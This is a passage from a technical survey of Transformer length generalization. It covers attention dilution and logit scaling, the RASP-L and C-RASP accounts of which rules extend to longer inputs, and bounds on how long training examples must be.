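To test this, they trained Transformers on parity, majority, FIRST and the average of the bits, with a separate model for each length from 4 to 30 and ten random starts per model. To measure sharpness, they took the runs that had learned the task, added random noise to the weights and recorded how much the outputs changed. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other tasks. When a model learned parity on 25 bits, its loss dropped suddenly and its sharpness jumped at the same moment. Training can therefore reach a sharp solution at one fixed length, at least in some runs.

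In another experiment, they trained models on random rules for strings of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The models generalized to the unseen strings by learning rules with lower average sensitivity than the true ones.

The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs, for models whose positions attend in both directions. It concerns the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. Average sensitivity also doesn't fully predict which functions Transformers struggle with. It is only 1 for FIRST, yet Chiang and Cholak found that Transformers trained on FIRST with strings of 10 bits did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) instead count the strings for which no single bit flip changes the answer. Parity and FIRST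 have none, and majority has many. They proved that randomly chosen weights almost surely give a function with many such strings once inputs are long enough. In their experiments, Transformers learned majority reliably.

### Scaling logits with length

FIRST depends on a single token, so the failure that Chiang and Cholak found at 1,000 bits is a direct case of dilution. For the learned solution they think likely, the first bit decides the answer on every string only if its logit advantage exceeds $\log(n-1)$. Training on short strings makes the advantage large enough for those strings, but not necessarily for longer ones. Their remedy is to multiply every logit by $\log n$. An advantage of $a$ then becomes $a \log n$, and the weight becomes

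$$\frac{n^a}{n^a + n - 1},$$

which approaches 1 if $a$ is above 1. If $a$ is below 1, the weight still fades, only more slowly. In the example at the start, $d = 5$ at 50 tokens corresponds to $a = 1.28$, and at 5,000 tokens the weight would be 0.91 instead of 0.03. With this change, models trained on FIRST with 10-bit strings were perfect at 1,000 bits. The benefit in translation from English to Vietnamese was much smaller. After training on sentences of up to 20 tokens, the score on longer ones rose from 11.4 to 12.4 BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

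This remedy doesn't extend to parity, which depends on every token. Hahn and Rofin note that their sharpness result still holds if the logits in the first layer grow with $\log n$.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) introduces SSMax, which multiplies logits by $s \log n$, where $n is the input length and $s$ is learned. SSMax helps most when the model trains with it from the start, but adding it to a trained model also helps somewhat. The increase in scaling with length seems to matter, in addition to the sharper attention it produces. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), multiplying all logits by 1.5 improved retrieval from long texts, but a factor that rose with position improved it more. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single factor for the whole model is too crude because heads differ in how much scaling they need.

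A more radical change is to let irrelevant tokens have a weight of exactly zero. Entmax does this by subtracting a threshold from the logits and setting any negative results to zero. Its simplest version turns the logits 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 into weights of about 0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0 and 0. Adding a thousand more tokens with logits of 1.4 or less would not change these weights. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) combined a milder version of entmax with learned, length-dependent scaling for each head, and called the combination ASEntmax. They trained small models at length 64 and measured how often the whole answer was right.

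| Task | Test length | Softmax | SSMax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up values by key | 16,384 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Looking up values by key | 65,536 | 3.0% | 26.7% | 95.3% |
| Copying | 4,096 | 85.5% | 95.8% | 86.6% |
| Reversing | 128 | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Reversing | 512 | 0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Sorting | 256 | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Sorting | 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dilution explains the lookup results well. Plain softmax keeps working on much longer inputs, scaling extends its range, and setting some attention weights to exactly zero extends it further. Dilution explains the reversal results less well. Going from 64 to 128 tokens lowers a weight of 0.9 only to about 0.82, which hardly explains why accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero, and SSMax doesn't prevent the fall. ASEntmax does, but this isn't clean evidence about dilution. Half the heads in these models used ALiBi,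 and entmax turns ALiBi's distance penalty into a hard cutoff beyond which tokens get no attention. ASEntmax therefore also protects these heads from distances that didn't occur in training.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that at 64,000 tokens, logarithmic scaling raised accuracy from 1 to 100 percent at finding one planted fact, and from 0 to 83 percent at finding the right one among several similar facts. On variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments, accuracy rose only from 0 to 21 percent. The scaled model was already weak at this task at 16,000 tokens, where it scored 19 percent, so scaling stopped the decline with length but did not give the model a reliable way to do the task.

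Veličković and colleagues tried a scaling factor that depends on how spread out a head's attention already is. A fine-tuned Gemma 2B did better with it on nearly all of thirty classical algorithms written out as text. When they added the factor to a model already trained to find the largest item, accuracy at 16,384 items rose only from 12.4 to 14.0 percent.

Huang and colleagues build the $\log n$ factor into the Transformers in their theory, because without it softmax attention cannot represent, at every input length, rules that depend on a few tokens. Their predictions about which rules extend to longer inputs therefore do not account for dilution, which still affects most deployed models.

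## Which rules training can recover at every length

The theory of Huang and colleagues grew out of a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues about simplicity. A rule that is simple for a recurrent network may not be simple for a Transformer, so Zhou and colleagues measured a rule's simplicity by how simply it can be written in a programming language built around the operations a Transformer performs.

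### The RASP-L conjecture

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed that language, RASP, in 2021. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Each line either applies one function at every position, as a feedforward block does, or gathers information from the positions that meet some condition, as an attention head does. The language has no loops or branches.

RASP still allows operations that are hard to learn, such as dividing a position number by two. A model can learn to halve positions up to 20 without learning to halve position 50. Zhou and colleagues removed such operations to make RASP-L, the "learnable" version. Its variables are small whole numbers, and a program may compare two positions or step to a neighboring one but may not do other arithmetic on positions.

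Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a Transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably extend a rule to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program expresses the rule at every length. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits them. This variety matters in practice, since models trained on counting runs that were all the same length did not extend the rule at all. They reason that Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data, but they do not claim that the trained weights look like that program.

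Researchers wrote short programs for counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying without repeated tokens, but found none for parity, addition or copying with repeats. Trained models also did better on longer inputs when the task had a short program. Models that had copied up to 40 distinct tokens in training copied 50 perfectly, and models trained to find the most frequent symbol in sequences of at most 10 were right about half the time on sequences of 60.

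Another experiment tested the measure of simplicity. The task was to say whether all 20 bits of a string were ones. In training, the last five bits were always ones, so a rule that ignored them fit the data perfectly. An earlier theory, which measures simplicity by polynomial degree, predicts that a model will learn to ignore those bits. But the trained Transformer correctly classified every test string whose zero was among the last five bits. In RASP-L, searching for a zero anywhere takes one line, and restricting the search to the first 15 positions takes more code.

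Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture is not fully formal. Finding the shortest program for a given training set is probably infeasible, and without an exact definition of RASP-L, nobody could prove that a rule has no program. Failing to write one for parity is weak evidence that none exists, especially since a different input format or written intermediate steps can make a short program possible.

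### A learner that prefers simple Transformers

Huang and colleagues replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealized learner. For each $n$, the learner picks a Transformer $T_n$ that can read up to $n$ tokens. $T_n$ must give the right output on every input of length up to $n/2$, and its complexity must be within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The theorem concerns whether $T_n$ is also right on inputs of length between $n/2$ and $n$.

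The complexity score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the sizes of the weights and the ranks of the value matrices (roughly, how many independent pieces of information a head can move). It also includes

$$\sum_{l,h}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|p_1^{\top}K_{l,h}^{\top}Q_{l,h}\,p_j\right|^2 ,$$

where $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and $K_{l,h}$ and $Q_{l,h}$ are the key and query matrices of head $h$ in layer $l$. Each term measures how strongly the head links two positions because of where they stand, whatever tokens they hold. The sum discourages links between distant positions, which short training inputs never test. The length of the vectors carries no penalty, because a model with APE needs more room as the number of positions grows.

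Each $n$ may have a different Transformer, so the proof needs a single object to represent the algorithm these Transformers share. Huang and colleagues call this object a Limit Transformer. It has one set of finite-precision weights for inputs of any length, and each attention logit has an extra term $\phi(j,i)$ that depends only on the two positions. The theorem applies to Limit Transformers that meet two conditions.

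- Periodic: the position vectors repeat after some fixed number of positions $\Delta$, so that $p_i = p_{i+\Delta}$.
- Local: $\phi(j,i)$ depends only on the distance between the positions, and is zero beyond some fixed distance $\tau$.

Such a model can distinguish odd positions from even ones and look one token back, but it cannot look back a distance that grows with the input's length, which copying a string with repeated tokens seems to require.

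The results of a separate experiment match these conditions. Huang and colleagues trained position vectors and weights directly to reproduce various attention patterns over 50 positions, then tested them over 100 and 150. Local patterns extended well when each vector had 256 entries, and periodic patterns did when each had 32. Patterns that were neither local nor periodic, such as attending only at prime-number distances, extended poorly.

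Theorem 7 states that two properties of a rule are equivalent:

1. A periodic and local Limit Transformer computes the rule at every length.
2. The complexity of the learner's choices stays below some ceiling, and beyond some $N_0$ every $T_n$ is right on all inputs up to length $n$.

The proof that the first property implies the second works by elimination. If a Limit Transformer computes the rule, the learner always has a solution of bounded complexity available, so the complexity of the solutions it chooses is also bounded. Only finitely many algorithms fall within that bound, because layers, heads, weight sizes and precision are all limited, a periodic encoding needs only $\Delta$ different vectors, and a local term needs only its values up to distance $\tau$. The hard part is to show that $\tau$ does not grow with $n$. The penalty on distant links prevents this, because a learner that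 kept adding them would have a higher score than one that did not.

Every wrong algorithm on this finite list first fails at some length. Suppose the list has three wrong algorithms, which first fail at lengths 12, 40 and 300. Once $n/2$ reaches 300, the training inputs rule out all three, and the learner can only choose an algorithm that is right at every length.

The limit on precision is essential here. A one-layer Transformer can compute whether $\alpha$ times the number of ones is at least the number of zeros, for any $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ this is majority. With $\alpha = 1.01$ the answers match majority on every string of up to 200 bits and first differ at 201 bits, on strings with 100 ones and 101 zeros. Values of $\alpha$ closer to 1 match majority up to greater lengths. With unlimited precision there would be infinitely many such alternatives, and no finite training length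 could eliminate them all.

### Programs made of counts

It is hard to tell directly whether a Limit Transformer can compute a rule, so Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, and extend it with information about position. Every line of a C-RASP program computes either a truth value or a whole number at each position $i$.

A truth value can record whether a given token is at $i$, whether one count is at most another, or a periodic fact about position, such as whether $i$ is even. It can also combine truth values computed earlier, using "and" and "not". A count is the number of positions up to $i$ where a truth value computed earlier holds, and it can be limited to a fixed, short distance from $i$. Programs can also add and subtract counts, use constants, and choose between two counts according to a truth value. The answer is the program's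 last truth value at the final position.

The program that checks whether a string contains *ab* has five lines. On the string b a b a they give:

| Line | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of a's exactly one position back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Is line 1 at least 1? | no | no | yes | no |
| 3. Is this token b, and line 2 true? | no | no | yes | no |
| 4. Number of positions so far where line 3 is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
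| 5. Is line 4 at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes |

Huang and colleagues proved that a periodic and local Limit Transformer can carry out any C-RASP program. Attention spread evenly over $i$ tokens gives a count divided by $i$, and a feedforward block can compare two such counts because they have the same divisor. Theorem 7 therefore covers every rule that has a C-RASP program. If the program uses no positional information, the guarantee also holds for NoPE.

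Majority needs only two counts and a comparison. Brackets of one type balance if the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. A program can mark each position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, then count the marks. The string ")(" has equal totals but a mark at the first position, so the program rejects it.

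For copying without repeats, the program records which pairs of neighboring tokens have occurred. After writing c, it allows d next if "c d" appeared in the input. This requires looking one position back, so the program exists with local position information and provably not without it. (With a fixed vocabulary, a string without repeats cannot grow forever. Huang and colleagues get around this by having the model copy the same string over and over. An extension of the language called C\*-RASP, which *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses, comes with a similar guarantee, and according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) the idealized training can then include a growing vocabulary.)

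### What counting cannot track

Parity has no C-RASP program, even with periodic and local position information. For any program, one can build strings from identical blocks, each with a single a surrounded by many b's. If the block length is a multiple of every period in the program, and the a's are too far apart for any local check to reach from one to the next, positional information does not help. The program would then have to tell an even number of identical blocks from an odd number. But as blocks are added, each count eventually grows at a steady rate, so each comparison between counts settles on one answer, while parity changes with every block.

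Last-write retrieval fails for a different reason. Huang and colleagues use a version with three symbols, in which a and b are writes, e means "do nothing", and the task is to decide whether the last write was b. Counting gives the number of a's and b's but not which came last, and a local check can miss the last write because any number of e's can follow it. The formal proof shows that a program for this task could also detect two b's with only e's between them, which an older theorem by Andreas Krebs rules out.

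Rules that look almost the same can fall on opposite sides of this boundary. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* compares strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. In the first kind, the b's are one ahead after b, when another b must follow, and again after bba, when an a must follow. These two situations strictly alternate, so a program can tell them apart by comparing how often the b's have been one ahead with how often they have been two ahead. In the second kind, the a's are one ahead after a and also after aab. These situations do not alternate, because the block ab produces only the first, so a program would have to know which event was the most recent. No program can do this without position information. Trained Transformers also differed sharply in how well they handled longer strings of the two kinds.

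### How much the first half can pass on

Copying arbitrary strings is impossible for a more basic reason, which also applies to Limit Transformers that do not come from a C-RASP program. Suppose one person holds the first $N$ symbols of an input and another holds the next $N$. The reason depends on how many bits the first person must send so that the second can work out everything the model computes in the second half.

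In an unrestricted Transformer, any later position could attend to any one earlier position alone, so the message might have to contain the whole first half. In a periodic and local Limit Transformer with limited precision, the keys in the first half, apart from a few near the boundary, fall into a fixed number of groups, and every position in a group gets the same attention weight. For each group, the first person therefore needs to send only the number of positions and the sum of their value vectors, each of which takes a number of bits proportional to $\log N$. Repeating this for every layer gives a total of $C \log N$ bits, where $C$ depends on the model but not on $N$.

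To copy a string of $N$ bits, the second half needs all $N$ of them. At $N = 1{,}024$, the model can pass on only $10C$ bits. With $C = 50$, that is 500 bits, about half of what it needs. With $C = 1{,}000$, this limit doesn't rule out copying at $N = 1{,}024$, but it does at $N = 16{,}384$, where the model can pass on only 14,000 bits. So a large model could copy quite long strings, but no single periodic and local Limit Transformer can copy strings of every length. Addition is at least as hard, because adding zero to a number means copying it.

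This argument cannot rule out parity or last-write retrieval, because parity needs only one bit from the first half of the input and last-write retrieval needs little more. Huang and colleagues showed only that C-RASP cannot compute these two rules, and it is still unknown whether periodic and local Limit Transformers can compute rules that C-RASP cannot.

### Testing the predictions

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. They trained models with APE and with NoPE on lengths up to 50 and measured accuracy at lengths 101 to 150. The table lists the algorithmic tasks and the results with APE.

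| Task | C-RASP program without position | C-RASP program with periodic and local position | In AC0 | Success at lengths 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of bits | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | none found | yes | no | yes |
| Most frequent of 26 letters | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sorting | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | no | yes | yes | yes |
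| Copying, repeated tokens | no | no | yes | no |
| Parity | no | no | no | no |
| Addition | no | no | yes | no |

Membership in C-RASP with position information predicts all eight results with APE, and membership in C-RASP without it predicts which tasks succeed with NoPE. Membership in AC0 predicts only three of the eight. Membership in TC0 can't distinguish the tasks, since TC0 contains every task in the table.

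Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. Models succeeded on all 13 and failed on the other four. Membership in AC0 also predicts these results fairly well, getting 15 of 17 right, so most of its disadvantage comes from the algorithmic tasks. Dot-depth, a standard measure of how complicated a regular language is, predicts them less well. Models handled longer inputs for a language of dot-depth 12 (brackets nested up to 12 deep) but failed to do so for last-write retrieval, which has dot-depth 2.

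Huang and colleagues' procedure favored success, because they chose each model's size by its accuracy at lengths 51 to 100 and, where possible, averaged only over runs that were perfect at the training lengths. The results therefore show whether a well-chosen model can extend a rule, but not how often an ordinary model does. The test lengths were also short. By the dilution formula, going from 50 to 150 tokens lowers an attention weight of 0.9 only to about 0.75, which may be why the theory predicted the results well even though it leaves out dilution.

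Four failures among 17 languages is a small sample. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* reports a larger test, made possible by an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. The experiments used 125 languages and models with NoPE, trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths up to 500. Models stayed nearly perfect well past the training length on languages with a C-RASP program, but usually failed soon after it on the others. Ten times as much training data did not change this pattern, which also held for 50 languages that were more complicated, with a training length of 200.

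Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2025. In their experiments, Transformers consistently failed on languages outside a smaller class, whose machines never return to a state they have left. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* points out that only three of the languages they tested were inside C-RASP but outside the smaller class. Li and Cotterell also trained models to classify whole strings as right or wrong, whereas the studies that support C-RASP trained models to predict something at every position. If this difference explains the disagreement, generalizing to longer inputs depends on the form of the training signal as well as on having a C-RASP program.

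### Where the guarantee stops

The idealized learner fits every input of up to half the final length. There are about 2.25 quadrillion bit strings of length 50 or less, and most of the models in these experiments saw at most two million examples. The learner also finds a solution close to the simplest one, whereas gradient descent may find a complicated one or none at all. Huang and colleagues give some reasons to think that real training favors similar solutions. With long vectors, standard random starting weights tend to keep the penalty on distant links small. In five small trained models, nearly all heads linked positions by distance alone, as the theorem assumes. But these observations don't prove that gradient descent will behave as the theorem predicts.

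The theorem covers APE and NoPE only. It does not cover RoPE or ALiBi, and RoPE in particular is common in large language models.

Theorem 7 also establishes less about failure than about success. If no periodic and local Limit Transformer computes a rule, the learner cannot both keep its complexity bounded and answer correctly up to length $n$. It might still generalize from $n/2$ to $n$ by choosing ever more complex models. Huang and colleagues can prove failure only when test lengths may exceed training lengths by any amount, not when they are at most double. That result applies to copying and addition, but it would apply to parity and last-write retrieval only if someone showed that Limit Transformers cannot compute those either. Trained models' failures on parity are well documented, but the theory does not yet prove them inevitable.

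Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, call C-RASP the most predictive account they know of, but discuss an apparent counterexample, parity restricted to strings with at most $k$ ones. For any fixed $k$, a C-RASP program can list the even numbers up to $k$ and check whether the count is one of them, like the learned table in the parity example at the start. The theory therefore guarantees success at every length, yet trained models fail even at $k = 50$. This failure is consistent with the theory because the guarantee begins only at $N_0$, and Theorem 7 does not estimate $N_0$. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general.

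## How long the training examples must be

Someone choosing training data needs to know how large $N_0$ is, which depends on how long inputs can get before two different rules give different answers. For example, a learner needs at least one string of 201 or more bits to tell majority from the rule that gives each 1 a weight of 1.01.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, turned this observation into a general measure called length complexity. Take all rules with a description of size at most $c$. For each pair of different rules $R$ and $R'$, find the shortest input $w$ on which their answers differ. The length complexity is the longest of these shortest inputs:

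$$f(c) = \max_{R \ne R'} \; \min\{\, |w| : R(w) \ne R'(w) \,\}.$$

If a learner sees the right answer for every input up to length $f(c)$, only one rule of size $c$ or less fits those answers. A learner can find a rule by trying rules in order of complexity and keeping the first that fits. Chen and colleagues proved that no other method can guarantee success with shorter examples.

For finite-state machines with $c$ states, examples of length up to $2c-2$ are enough to identify the rule. Parity needs two states, so strings of at most two bits identify it. The empty string is even and "1" is odd, so the machine needs one state for each answer. The answers for 0, 1, 10 and 11 then show where each bit leads from each state. A learner that prefers simple Transformers would learn almost nothing from the same strings, because it chooses among a different set of rules. Length complexity therefore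 depends on the whole class of rules being considered, and parity can be easy to identify in one class and hard or impossible in another.

### Bounds for one and two layers

Chen and colleagues bounded the necessary length of training examples for two kinds of program in C-RASP, the language of counts and comparisons. Examples of length $O(T^2)$ are enough for one-layer programs with constants no larger than $T$. For a restricted kind of two-layer program with $K$ heads, the bound is $T^{O(K)}$, so each extra head can multiply the required length by a fixed power of $T$.

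*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) studies Limit Transformers instead of programs. Its proof replaces a long input with a short one that produces nearly the same output. The output of a one-layer model depends mostly on the proportions of the tokens that receive attention. If 30 percent of those tokens in a million-token input are a's, a much shorter input with the same proportions gives nearly the same output. Two models with the same output on the short input must therefore have nearly the same output on the long one. With two layers, the short input must also preserve how the proportions change along the sequence, which can be done by suitably selecting random stretches of the long input.

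For a one-layer transformer, the sufficient training length is the larger of two quantities, up to a constant factor. One grows polynomially with the size of the weights, the vocabulary, the period of the position encoding and the accuracy required. The other is $2^{p/\gamma}$, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between two different attention logits. At lengths beyond $2^{p/\gamma}$, every token without the highest logit gets a weight that rounds to zero. With 16 bits, this threshold is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and about 4.3 billion for a gap of one half. Izzo and colleagues note that attention can concentrate this way at much shorter lengths, as it did in a model they trained.

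They also trained one-layer models on tasks such as averaging the bits at every fifth position, and two-layer models on working out which tokens had followed earlier occurrences of the last few tokens, and how often. As test inputs got longer, the error leveled off, at a lower value when training inputs were longer and at a higher value when the period, the vocabulary or the pattern to be matched was larger. In all these tasks, the answer is a proportion or a function of proportions, where a small error matters much less than it does in parity.

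### Why two layers have no computable bound

These bounds apply to restricted classes of models. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that for two-layer C-RASP programs in general, length complexity grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists. The new proof turns each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and no strings otherwise.

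1. Break the equation into smaller ones of the forms $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$.
2. Represent each value by a number of letters, so that three x's mean $x = 3$. The program can then check constants and sums by comparing counts.
3. Represent a product by repeated blocks. For $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, the string is xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY (the spaces are only for reading). At every y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. If the letters also come in the right order, each block has as many z's as there are x's, and the total number of z's is the product.
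4. Join the strings for all the small equations with a separator, and check that each variable has the same value in every part.

The capital letters in step 3 are needed because the program's counts start at the beginning of the string and never reset. Each Z cancels one earlier z, so the program can measure each block separately.

If the equation has no solution, this program gives the same answers as the rule that rejects everything. If it has one, the two first differ on the shortest string that represents a solution. Anyone who could compute a limit on the length of that string could test every string up to the limit and so find out whether the equation has a solution. No procedure can do this for all equations, so no computable limit exists.

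Even a short equation can require extremely long strings. The smallest solution of $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$ with $y$ at least 1 has $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$. The string for this solution contains $x^2$ copies of one letter, which is more than three quintillion. On every shorter string, the program for this equation gives the same answer as the rule that rejects everything.

The theorem does not contradict the earlier bounds. The two-layer programs that Chen and colleagues studied have no added constants, so they cannot check, for example, that brackets are never nested more than four deep. Izzo and colleagues assumed that a feedforward block's output changes only gradually with its input, but testing whether two counts are exactly equal seems to need a sudden jump.

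### What fixed precision changes

The proof requires attention that can compare counts of any size. A model that also rounds its attention weights to a fixed number of bits can count only up to some threshold. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that, for such models, length complexity is computable and exponential in the size of the program. Some programs do require examples this long. A program for "exactly 1,000,000 a's" needs only seven digits for its constant, but it gives the same answers as "reject everything" on all strings of fewer than a million symbols.

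This class is narrower than the set of rules that trained Transformers extend to longer inputs. Henry and colleagues point out that it excludes majority, which is one of those rules.

An exponential length allows a doubly exponential number of strings, but a learner doesn't need all of them. Zetzsche and colleagues compress strings by writing a repeated part once with the number of repeats, so a million a's take only a few characters. They proved that if two different programs both have one layer, or both count only up to a threshold, they always disagree on some string with a short compressed form. There are only exponentially many short compressed forms, so an exponential number of examples is enough.

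This result helps to explain the failures on parity restricted to strings with at most $k$ ones. The size of the C-RASP program for this rule grows with $k$, so the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with $k$. Describing the rule "more than $k$ ones" only requires writing down $k$, which takes about $\log k$ digits, so its bound is polynomial in $k$. Consistent with these bounds, models in experiments handled longer inputs much better on the second rule, although an upper bound cannot show that restricted parity needs exponentially many examples.

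### Longer examples or more of them

In practice, a learner sees only a sample of the possible strings. Henry and colleagues study how well it does with $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols, from an alphabet of size $s$. Their theory covers Transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding. The idealized learner draws random weights until they fit every training example.

To compare the learned rule with the true one, the proof uses a finite-state machine that reads the input and records whether the two rules have disagreed yet. The machine never returns to a state it has left, and it can change state at most $C$ times. Until the outcome is settled, at least one of the $s$ symbols changes the machine's state, so a random symbol does so with probability at least $1/s$. The chance that a random string of length $K$ settles the outcome is therefore at least $\Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s)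 \ge C)$, the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on strings up to any length $M \ge K$ is then at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B_\delta}{N \cdot \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C)} .$$

Here $B_\delta$ grows with the size of the model, the size of a Transformer that computes the true rule, and the required confidence. If $K$ is below $C$, the probability in the denominator is zero, and the bound gives no guarantee, however many examples there are.

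The table below shows the formula's results for two symbols and $C = 10$. The third column compares the number of examples with the minimum, which applies when strings are very long. The last column multiplies that figure by the length to compare total training tokens.

| Training length $K$ | $\Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/2) \ge 10)$ | Examples needed, relative to the minimum | Relative number of tokens |
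|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1.13 | 28 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0003 | 40 |

At length 10, a string is sure to settle the outcome only if every symbol moves the machine on, which may happen in only one string in 1,024. Doubling the length removes nearly all of the need for extra examples. Beyond about 25 symbols, longer strings use more tokens but barely reduce the number of examples needed. Henry and colleagues proved that a training length of $sC$, which is 20 here, gives an error bound within a factor of two of the best possible for the same number of tokens. They also constructed rules and input distributions for which the error depends on $N$ and the probability that a string is sure to settle the outcome in the same way as the bound does, so the trade-off is not merely the result of a loose proof.

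They tested the prediction with ordinary gradient-based training on three families of tasks. In the first, the model had to say whether all $k$ letters of an alphabet had appeared so far. In the second, it had to detect whether there were at least $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's. In the third, it had to list the letters that had followed earlier occurrences of the current letter. They varied the number and length of the training strings and tested on strings five times as long, with ten random starts per setting. A string counted as correct only if every output was right.

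In the alphabet task with 15 letters, about three in a million random strings of length 15 contain every letter, compared with about 80 percent of strings of length 62. A model trained on the shorter strings would hardly ever see a positive example. In all three families, the settings that reached 75 percent accuracy with the fewest tokens typically used fewer, longer strings. More complex versions of each task generally needed longer strings and more of them.

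This evidence supports the general shape of the trade-off but not its numerical values. Henry and colleagues kept only runs with perfect accuracy on the training data, so their results exclude cases where training itself failed. Their theorem's value of $C$ also involves constants that become enormous at ordinary precision, so it can't be used to determine how long the examples for a particular task should be.

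### What the bounds mean for ordinary training

The uncomputability theorem rules out a general method that takes any limit on program size and returns a training length sufficient for all programs within that limit. The theorem concerns the hardest programs of each size, so it doesn't imply that majority or sorting needs long examples.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* argues that ordinary training must have a harder time than an idealized learner that sees every string up to a given length and fits them all perfectly. This is right if the aim is a guarantee for every program in the class. But a training run only has to find one rule. If gradient descent tends to find that rule rather than others that fit the same examples, it can succeed even when the examples are too short to rule the others out. It would then fail whenever one of the others was the true rule.

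If two rules agree on every short string, more short examples cannot distinguish between them. Adding parameters doesn't eliminate any of the rules that fit the examples, and may add new ones. Under Henry and colleagues' bounds, a larger model can therefore need longer examples. Their experiments showed a weaker and less regular effect of model size. Extra layers made performance on longer strings substantially worse in the alphabet task but sometimes improved it in others, and wider vectors made little difference.

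*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* describes a similar pattern that Rodrigo Nogueira, Zhiying Jiang and Jimmy Lin found in 2021 when training models to add. After training on 15-digit numbers, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters all failed to add 20-digit numbers. After training on 30-digit numbers, models could add 60-digit numbers, and beyond a certain amount of data, more examples made little difference. Here too, the length of the examples mattered more than the size of the model, though the bounds for C-RASP do not explain this result because addition has no C-RASP program.

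## Experiments on rules that need the right earlier token

In both copying and addition, each output usually depends on only a few earlier tokens, whereas parity depends on all of them. Experiments show that how well a model extends a rule to longer inputs depends on how it can find the relevant tokens, as well as how many there are. If only the number mattered, copying would be one of the easiest rules to extend, because the next token is always a copy of a single earlier one.

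### A fixed number of relevant tokens

In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions a small, fixed number of relevant tokens is enough for length generalization. They call a task *k*-sparse if the correct output is a function of *k* tokens, where neither *k* nor the function changes with input length. All other tokens are random filler. For example, suppose a random sequence ends with a two-token phrase that also occurs earlier, and the task is to give the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Whether the input has 50 tokens or 5,000, the answer depends on five of them: the two at the end, the two that match them and the one after the match.

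Their idealized model is an attention head that gives weights to sets of $k$ tokens instead of single tokens:

$$h(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\sum_{S}\frac{\exp(g_0(S,x_S))}{\sum_{S'}\exp(g_0(S',x_{S'}))}\;g_1(x_S).$$

Here $S$ is a set of $k$ positions and $x_S$ the tokens at those positions. The function $g_0$ gives the set a logit, and $g_1$ gives it a value. The learner picks the $g_0$ and $g_1$ with the lowest average error on inputs of $L/2$ to $L$ tokens. The theorem bounds the error at a greater length $\bar L$ if four conditions hold:

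- Some choice of $g_0$ and $g_1$ has an error of at most $\delta$ at every length.
- The logits depend on the distances between positions, not on the positions themselves.
- The head ignores any set that spans more than a fixed number of positions, and $L$ is at least four times that number.
- The relevant tokens have similar arrangements in short and long inputs. A number $\eta_\ell$ measures how much the probabilities of these arrangements can differ for inputs up to length $\ell$.

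The error at length $\bar L$ is then at most $\eta_L\,\eta_{\bar L}\,L\,\bar L^2\,\delta$. If an exact solution exists, $\delta$ is zero and so is the error. Otherwise the bound is very loose: in a simple case where $\eta_\ell = \ell$, the bound for going from 50 to 500 tokens is about 300 billion times $\delta$.

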